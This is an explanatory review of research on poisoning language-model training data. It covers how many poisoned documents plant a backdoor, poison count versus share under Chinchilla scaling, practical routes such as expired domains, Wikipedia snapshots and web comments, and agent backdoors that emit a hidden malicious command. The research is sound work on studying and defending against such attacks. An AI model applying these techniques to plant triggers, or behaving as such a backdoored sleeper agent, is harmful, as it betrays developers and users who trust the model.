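# Data Poisoning Thresholds, Sparse and Diffuse Influence, and Backdoor Defense

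## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters the training examples of a machine learning model, and the developer unknowingly trains the model to do something the attacker chose. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the input. Without the trigger, the model works as its developer intended. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are vulnerable because most of their training text comes from the public web, where attackers can publish text, and there is too much of it for anyone to read.

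### What the attacker can reach

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, the corpus. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. This phase usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. Preference training then teaches it to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for results such as solving a math problem correctly. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more of selected text and 50 to 100 billion of long documents,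 followed by the three post-training stages. Training the larger model took about 56 days, including nine for post-training.

An attacker who targets pretraining can plant text in many places but knows almost nothing about how the model will be trained or used. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only add documents to the corpus, with any content, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the training settings or the deployed model's prompt format. The attacker also cannot choose when the model sees the poison during training, because the documents land at random positions. The developer then post-trains the model on clean private data, so the backdoor also has to survive this step.

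Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and poisoning one affects the model's final behavior more directly. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that instruction and preference data often come from third parties whose honesty the developer cannot fully check. In fine-tuning data, the attacker can change both prompts and answers, so that requests the model should refuse get compliant replies whenever the trigger is present. In preference data, the attacker only needs to change which of two answers is marked as better. The attacker still does not touch the training code or the model's weights, and attackers who poison different stages do not need to know about each other. It is less clear how easily an outsider could gain access to the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on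 LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web.

### A model that switches language

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a relatively harmless backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with poisoned text mixed in, and the model learned to switch from English to German after a code word.

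Three percentages describe how well this worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior, here the switch to German. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain a string resembling the code word but not the code word itself. The attack success rate means little alone, since a model that answered everyone in German would score 100%. Clean accuracy rules out that model, and near-trigger accuracy rules out one that switches at any odd-looking string. An attacker wants all three to be high. Souly and colleagues reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% in several runs, and the poisoned models they checked lost nothing on the other two measures.

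Suppose the developer tests this model on ten thousand ordinary English prompts. None contains the code word, so the model answers every prompt in English, as an unpoisoned model would. Testing a hundred thousand more such prompts would not help, because the developer would have to find the trigger itself. If near-trigger accuracy is high, even a close guess produces nothing suspicious. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10^15 possible three-token triggers.

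Hu and colleagues found little sign of a backdoor in poisoned models tested without the trigger. They pretrained models from scratch on a poisoned corpus, then post-trained them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The hidden behavior was to produce a planted command. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. On a held-out set of ordinary command-line requests, the finished agents produced the planted command in 0.0% of samples. With the trigger present, the most successful version produced it at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. That version's trigger was ordinary text that can appear in the intended victim's work without the attacker's help, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after deployment. A test might include such a trigger by accident, but only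 if it happened to imitate the victim's setting. Safety researchers use the term "sleeper agents" for models whose backdoors outlast safety training.

Researchers count successful attacks differently, and "at least once in 32 tries" is only one criterion. Sanderson and colleagues read the responses themselves and counted the harmful ones. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Instead of using a percentage for that backdoor, they measured the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. Attack success rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition of success.

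### Poison count and poison share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data. The poison share, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is the fraction of all training data that is poisoned. The choice of measure hardly matters on a small dataset, but on a web-scale corpus the two can lead to opposite conclusions about how hard an attack is.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried. One person could write that many. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them hold 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that corpus. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed a poison share of 0.1%, which would require 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

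A poisoning percentage also depends on which examples are counted in the total. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning 2% of refusal examples gave an attack success rate above 90% directly after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning set had 4,500 refusals among 24,500 examples, so the 2% amounts to 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set. Similarly, a threshold is the smallest poison count or share at which a given behavior appears at a given success rate, so the number is meaningless unless both are stated.

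Count and share come apart as models grow because developers enlarge the corpus along with the model. The standard reference for how much is Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more text, and trained over 400 models to find out. One of their three methods fits the final prediction error, or loss, to the formula

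L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain even for a perfect model. The other two terms are the cost of having too few parameters and the cost of having too little text. Computation C is roughly 6 × N × D, so with C fixed, more of one means less of the other. Minimizing the loss under that constraint makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, grow as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal the exponent is zero, and the ratio stays the same at every budget. The fitted values are close to equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes in repeating the derivation, and the ratio comes out near 20 tokens per parameter. Double the model and you should double the text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained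 on 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat a model four times its size that had cost the same computation. Researchers have called training at this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal" ever since.

The table applies both measures to their estimates of compute-optimal corpus size, assuming poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each.

| Parameters | Compute-optimal tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
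|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | about 12,000 | 0.002% |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | about 122,000 | 0.0002% |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | about 890,000 | 0.00003% |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | about 12.6 million | 0.000002% |

If planting a backdoor requires poisoning a fixed share of the training data, the number of documents an attacker needs grows in proportion to the corpus, which protects large models. But if it takes a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers more places to insert them.

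Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) reviewed published figures for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among the standard ("dense") ones with 1 to 10 billion parameters. A poisoning experiment at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 therefore dilutes a given number of documents about fifty times less than ordinary practice would at the same model size. Some developers train on the same text several times, which may account for part of the difference. In that case, the model also trains on each poisoned document several times.

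### Routes into the corpus

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training set and studied the consequences. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration that outsiders could do this to datasets in real use. Many image datasets are only lists of web links with captions, so the picture at a link can change after the curators have seen it. Some of the linked domains had expired and were for sale, and an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images, for $60 a year. To test whether an even smaller share could affect a model, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of trials.

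Their other case was text from Wikipedia. Its moderators undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever is on a page when they are taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents in a snapshot, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They concede that edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that. They did not poison any public dataset, and they found no signs that anyone else had poisoned the two image collections they searched.

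In response to the disclosure, six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has changed since collection. But rejecting every file that fails this check would also discard images that site owners had only resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and most of the mismatches were of this kind.

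Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, where an attacker has no list or schedule to work from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in public comment sections would survive data processing. They replaced comments in archived pages with their own text, without posting on live sites, and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The inserted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters for format, language and quality. Taken together, these rates mean the text would get through on 0.13% of the pages an attacker might try.

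At that rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages for 250 to arrive, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated posting. This is only loosely comparable to the 250-document result. The poisoned documents in that experiment ran to 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' inserted comments averaged 37.5 words on pages of otherwise innocent text, so 250 of these pages would be a much smaller dose. The models they trained on such comments also learned a general preference for one brand over another, without a trigger. The 0.13% figure may be too high, because it comes from a single public pipeline and ignores spam protection that can't be seen in an archived page. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's sites, failed entirely because the plain text that the pipeline keeps doesn't include the ad's content.

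The filters passed poisoned and clean pages at similar rates, 5.5% for pages with planted comments and 7.2% for pages with their natural ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, saw the same with material that people are feeding to crawlers. Some opponents of AI run tools that answer crawlers with nonsense, or with fluent text and code containing deliberate errors. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Far less has turned up in finished training data. A search of more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a widely used public corpus, found one page. These tools aim to waste crawlers' resources or degrade models, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so this is evidence about whether such material gets into training data, not about whether it plants backdoors. But they also ran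 poisoned examples from three published backdoor attacks through public filtering pipelines, and these survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

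## Evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough

The 0.1% poison share assumed in earlier work on pretraining comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether the effects of poisoning during pretraining survive post-training. The team trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks. Three used a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, repeat the contents of its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers toward a particular product or a false claim. At a poison share of 0.1%, all but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The team then repeated the gibberish attack, their most potent, with less poison. It clearly worked at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

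If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, large models would be protected because an attacker would need so many documents. In Olmo 3's corpus, a share of 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless thought it practical to poison 0.1% of a corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they used, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, so edits to Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of the corpus. This argument is weaker for newer corpora. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same edits would reach about 0.004% of its documents.

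However, the experiments could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed while the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to vary the data without varying the model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination with three random seeds. This produced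 72 models, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

The planted behavior was the gibberish attack from the earlier study. Researchers can measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only once the model has learned to write code on request.

The measure was perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and if the tokens of a text had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

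exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a 20-sided die. The team had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50 in all models. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a rise at which the text was already visibly degraded.

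With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training was about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 in the other three, far above that criterion. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 in all four models, and their curves overlapped for most of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

The table lists the runs at 20 tokens per parameter. Its last column is based on Anthropic's description of the published learning curves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

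| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents | Poisoned documents processed when the backdoor appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | about 100 to 125 |
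| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens | about 100 to 125 |

The largest model learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest, even though it processed about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, over 20 times as much as the smallest did.

In the runs with half and double the data, a model with 600 million parameters acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The same was true at 2 billion parameters. This is evidence against the whole explanation being that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by extra clean text. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data, and across the twentyfold range in the table, a larger corpus always comes with a larger model.

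The older results also fit a fixed amount of poison. Zhang and colleagues found that one million poisoned tokens were enough and 100,000 were not clearly enough. In the newer study, the attack succeeded with 250 documents (420,000 tokens) and failed with 100 (168,000 tokens). The comparison is rough, since Zhang and colleagues used shorter documents and measured the gibberish after post-training, but both studies place the threshold somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

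### Density and gradient steps

Souly and colleagues then used the backdoor that switches Pythia from English to German to test how the arrangement of the poison matters. Unlike gibberish, the German output is still fluent and on topic, so the experiment also checked that the first result did not depend on one crude behavior.

Pythia was trained in batches of 1,024 stretches of text. The team varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and whether every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch was poisoned. Overall, the poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with a low poison share had processed far more clean text by then.

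The density within a batch did make a difference. When batches contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total before the attack worked. To explain this, Souly and colleagues proposed that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the model's parameters. For a batch of B examples, the simplest version of training changes the parameters θ to

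θ − (η/B) × Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Fifty poisoned examples in a single batch contribute to one update. Spread over fifty batches, they contribute to fifty, and each of these starts from parameters that the earlier ones have already moved.

To a first approximation, fifty examples in one batch move the parameters as far in total as fifty examples spread one per batch, so the formula alone does not imply that spreading them works better. The advantage of spreading must come from something this approximation leaves out, such as how the gradient changes after each step or how the optimizers used in practice rescale steps.

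For an attacker on the open web, counting poisoned documents is nearly the same as counting the gradient steps that contain them. Pythia's full training run has 143,000 steps. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over it at random, the chance that any two share a batch is about one in five, so almost every document gets its own gradient step without any effort by the attacker.

The number of steps can't be the only thing that matters, though. The team also took three checkpoints of Pythia that had processed 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high attack success rate after four such batches. Four steps were enough because they contained over 4,000 poisoned examples. More poison in a step evidently helps, with diminishing returns. Souly and colleagues left the hypothesis for others to investigate and ran no experiment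 that varied the number of steps while holding everything else fixed.

The team also stopped adding poison and continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one case, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. The team had only three such runs to compare, so they drew no conclusion about which ways of mixing make a backdoor last. Near-trigger accuracy had dropped somewhat during heavy poisoning, but it recovered quickly on clean text. Poisoning early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to find.

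### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little compute, so experiments can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. They varied the total dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the hundredfold difference in data had little effect.

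The team searched for simple formulas that would fit these results. For Llama, with n as the total number of examples and β as the number of poisoned ones, they found

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Writing s for the success rate and solving for β gives

β = ln( ln n / ln(0.86/s) ) / ln(1/0.86)

Dataset size enters the formula only as the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so the attacker needs ln(5/3)/0.151, or between three and four, more poisoned examples, whatever the desired success rate. Under the corresponding formula for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the increase is about five. The best formula for Pythia's pretraining did not include dataset size. These formulas describe the data well but are a poor basis for extrapolation. The team warns that many functions fit equally well, and that permitting different operations could have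 produced a different formula.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to plant both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. The switch to German reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. The harmful-request backdoor took more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning works.

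These results hold when the poisoned examples are scattered at random. When they all came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough to create the backdoor but 20 were not, and fewer were enough if the model had been fine-tuned on less clean data first. So clean data can affect whether the attack works even when the number of poisoned examples stays the same. An attacker who publishes text on the web can't control the order, but one who supplies a batch of fine-tuning data might be able to.

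### Model size before 2025

Two earlier studies found that larger models can be easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on many tasks with written instructions. Of the roughly 5,000 training examples, 100 were poisoned to teach the models to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive, so that a hateful comment containing it would pass as harmless. On thirteen tasks absent from the training data, the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all test inputs containing the phrase. The smallest model's error rate was less than half as high.

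The same study also found a result in the opposite direction. When Wan and colleagues tried to make the phrase ruin the model's answers on any task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance and the largest lost 25.0.

The results on training time bear on the gradient-step hypothesis. The models went through the training data ten times, so they processed each of the 100 poisoned examples ten times. The attack worked on 21.4% of test inputs after two passes and 92.8% after ten. Lowering the learning rate tenfold cut the final figure to 29.9%. These results fit better with an effect that depends on the number and size of the updates that involve poison than with one that depends only on the number of different poisoned documents, which stayed the same.

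Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied model size more systematically in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained politically slanted answers, and the third contained a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. In regressions on the logarithm of model size, the learned behavior increased with model size for all three datasets. The increase was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political slant (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129).

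One model family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison. Without Gemma 2, the slope for the backdoor also becomes statistically significant. But the paper's analysis suggests that Gemma 2's reverse trend on the other two datasets was probably real, which is a reason to include it. The evidence that larger models learn backdoors more easily is therefore weaker than the evidence that they learn bad behavior in general more easily.

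Both studies kept the dataset the same while the model grew, so they measured the effect of model size alone. Their results are consistent with the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, in which the two largest models learned the backdoor after somewhat fewer documents than the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that if clean data slightly dilutes the poison, the greater efficiency of larger models may offset it.

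### How constant the number is

Souly and colleagues tried only three poison counts in pretraining. The end results alone show that the threshold lies above 100 documents and at or below 250 for every model, so it could be 110 for one size and 240 for another. "Near-constant" therefore means constant to within a factor of about two, while the corpus grew more than twentyfold. This is still enough to reject the idea that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data. If the smallest model needed at least 100 documents and the requirement grew in proportion to the data, the largest would have needed at least 2,100.

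The learning curves give a more precise estimate of how many documents are needed, because a model trained on 500 poisoned documents processes them gradually. In the 500-document runs, all four model sizes began to produce gibberish after 20 to 25% of training, when they had processed 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the 250-document runs, where the poison was half as dense, this began after about 140 to 150 documents for the two largest models and nearly 190 for the smallest. A lower density of poison may therefore require slightly more documents, but these numbers are read off a graph of a few noisy runs, and the 2-billion-parameter model does not show the effect.

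*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters more, using many more settings, though in fine-tuning and for a different behavior. Its backdoor made an agent issue a hidden malicious command alongside the one the user wanted. The study included 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even where poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When the runs were grouped by poison share, success rates showed no steady trend. This supports the claim that count matters more than share, but the count needed was several times higher than for the gibberish backdoor.

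Near the threshold, success also depended heavily on chance. At one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. With three seeds per setting, Souly and colleagues could easily miss an effect of this kind near the threshold, but they would be unlikely to miss one at 500 documents, where the runs agree.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate on GPT-3.5-turbo over a sixteenfold range, the number needed for a success rate above 80% fell from 90 at the lowest rate to 20 at the highest. A hundredfold change in the amount of clean data had a much smaller effect. A threshold of 250 documents therefore applies to one behavior and one training recipe, and it could change considerably for a different behavior or recipe.

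It is also unclear what the attacker needs a fixed number of. All the poisoned documents in the pretraining runs were made with the same recipe and had similar lengths, so the number of documents, the number of poisoned tokens and the number of times the trigger appears all rose together. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make that page bigger. Nobody in these studies tested whether one enormous page would have the same effect as 250 ordinary ones. Under the gradient-step hypothesis, it might, if the developer's software splits the page into pieces and spreads them over many batches.

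The "clean data" in the fine-tuning experiments was mostly harmless questions and answers. For each poisoned example, the Llama experiments also included one harmful request without the trigger that the model refused. These refusals are the only clean examples that compete directly with the backdoor, and their number grew in step with the number of poisoned examples. The hundredfold increase in clean data was all harmless material. More refusals might have diluted the poison further. However, Sanderson and colleagues reached a success rate above 90% with 90 poisoned examples among 4,500 refusals, so a ratio of about fifty refusals to one poisoned example did not prevent the attack.

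Theory has not yet settled how far the pattern should hold. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a much simpler model exactly and found that dilution makes the attack only modestly harder. Cutting the poison share a hundredfold requires a trigger about three times as strong, compared with ten times in models that do not learn their own features. Share remains the natural measure for other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general quality on clean text declines as a power of the poison share.

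### Larger models, harmful behaviors and post-training

A constant threshold for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters is not enough to show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. The threshold would also have to stay constant for much larger corpora and apply to behaviors that an attacker wants, and the backdoor would have to survive everything the developer does after pretraining.

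Experiments suggest that a fixed number of documents may also be enough in larger corpora, but the evidence is incomplete. The largest corpus tested had 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's is more than twenty times larger, so 250 documents would make up only 0.000007% of it, with an average of over 20 billion tokens of clean text between them. The experiments increased corpus size by about the same factor with no sign that the attack weakened, but they also made the model larger and used at most 40 tokens per parameter. The results may not apply to a small model trained on a thousand tokens per parameter, as is now common, because it gets far more clean text without the extra efficiency that may come with size. Anthropic also lists the behavior of larger models as an open question.

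The second point is more doubtful. The behaviors planted in pretraining, gibberish and a switch to German, are easy to learn. Souly and colleagues planted a harmful behavior only in fine-tuning, because testing one planted in pretraining would have meant completing every pretraining run and then post-training each model. Before safety training, a model that continues harmful text is doing what pretraining taught it, so a backdoor for harmful requests can't show up until the developer has trained the model to refuse.

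Zhang and colleagues did go through these steps, and their harmful-request attack is the one that failed. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as 250 documents contain. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones on triggered requests. The trigger still affected the models, but they often responded with incoherent text. The researchers thought the models, which were trained on only about 5% of the full corpus, might not have been capable enough to learn the behavior.

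Bowen and colleagues saw a similar difference between behaviors when they fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial models. With at most 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4 and GPT-4o became almost as politically biased as the scale allowed, but most of the models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the highest dose. As Hu and colleagues point out, the earlier pretraining studies all tested what chatbots write rather than what agents do, and the thresholds found so far are higher for agents.

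Whether the backdoor survives post-training seems to depend on what the post-training data contains. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models that had the German backdoor, using 2,000 examples in which a German question gets an English answer. The attack success rate dropped almost to zero. On poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behavior, as safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary chat data doesn't oppose gibberish in this way, which may be why the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001% while their harmful-request attack disappeared at 0.1%. If so, developers' normal training is most likely to weaken the backdoors they most want to prevent.

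A larger model might even help the developer at this stage. Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference remained after supervised fine-tuning. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect it had after pretraining, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. However, this was a general preference without a trigger, and the models were all small. The strongest counterexample is Hu and colleagues' command-line agent, whose backdoor was planted in pretraining and survived all of its agent training, although their attacker could poison up to 0.1% of the corpus.

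## Why some behaviors need far more poison

The 250-document figure is for one behavior, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured before any post-training. Researchers who planted other behaviors, poisoned other training stages or defined success differently have found thresholds from about two dozen examples to hundreds of thousands of documents. Because a threshold depends on the behavior, training stage and success criterion, it is a mistake to quote one as a property of language models.

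### A planted command at three model sizes

The most demanding case so far is the command-line agent of Hu and colleagues, because the backdoor is planted in pretraining and has to produce an action. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture and the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb for each. They then trained every model on clean data: about 129,000 examples of terminal use and general instructions, 15,000 safety examples, 9,369 preference pairs and, with reinforcement learning, 200 command-line tasks. They counted a response as a success if it contained the planted command with the attacker's web address.

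A poison share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. Each had roughly 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for the gibberish backdoor, so the total number of poisoned tokens was about 240 times larger. Half of the experiments used an ordinary-text trigger, a kind of file path that would appear in the victim's own requests. The others used a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

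| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two rates differ so much because 32 tries give the attack 32 chances. If a try succeeded with the same probability p on every prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

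1 − (1 − p)^32

For p = 1.8%, this is 44%. The measured figure for the rare string was 10.5%, so the successes must have fallen on a minority of prompts. About one try in six worked on those prompts, and none worked on the rest.

Hu and colleagues prefer the more lenient measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the agent would receive 32 different requests rather than the same one 32 times, and eventually one would be of the susceptible kind. At 1.8% per request, the chance of at least one success in 32 different requests is around 40%, well above the published 10.5%. The per-try rate is the right measure for a single request.

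Chance also had a large effect. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended between 24.4% and 83.5% on the one-in-32 measure. The largest model's three runs were more consistent, ending between 87.9% and 96.7%. Every model trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so the rise with model size comes from the model alone. This agrees with the fine-tuning results of Bowen and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

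The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the user's requests also differed. In prompts with the ordinary-text trigger, the user asked the agent to set something up, and the planted command is a plausible way to do that. In prompts with the rare string, the user asked for unrelated jobs, such as searching files, and the team had removed any request to download or install software. To run the planted command there, the agent had to depart from what the user wanted. Some of the gap may therefore come from the requests rather than the trigger.

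### What happens with fewer documents

Hu and colleagues also trained models on much less poison. With 250 poisoned documents, the planted command never appeared after post-training in five runs. Those runs covered all three model sizes with the ordinary-text trigger and the two smaller sizes with the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the highest result in four runs was 1.4% on the one-in-32 measure. In that run, the command appeared for 14 of 1,000 prompts and in about 22 of 32,000 responses.

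With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results varied widely, with the 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameter models ending at 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively. Each figure comes from one run, and each model had its own corpus of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens, close to the compute-optimal amount. At 4 billion parameters, 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500.

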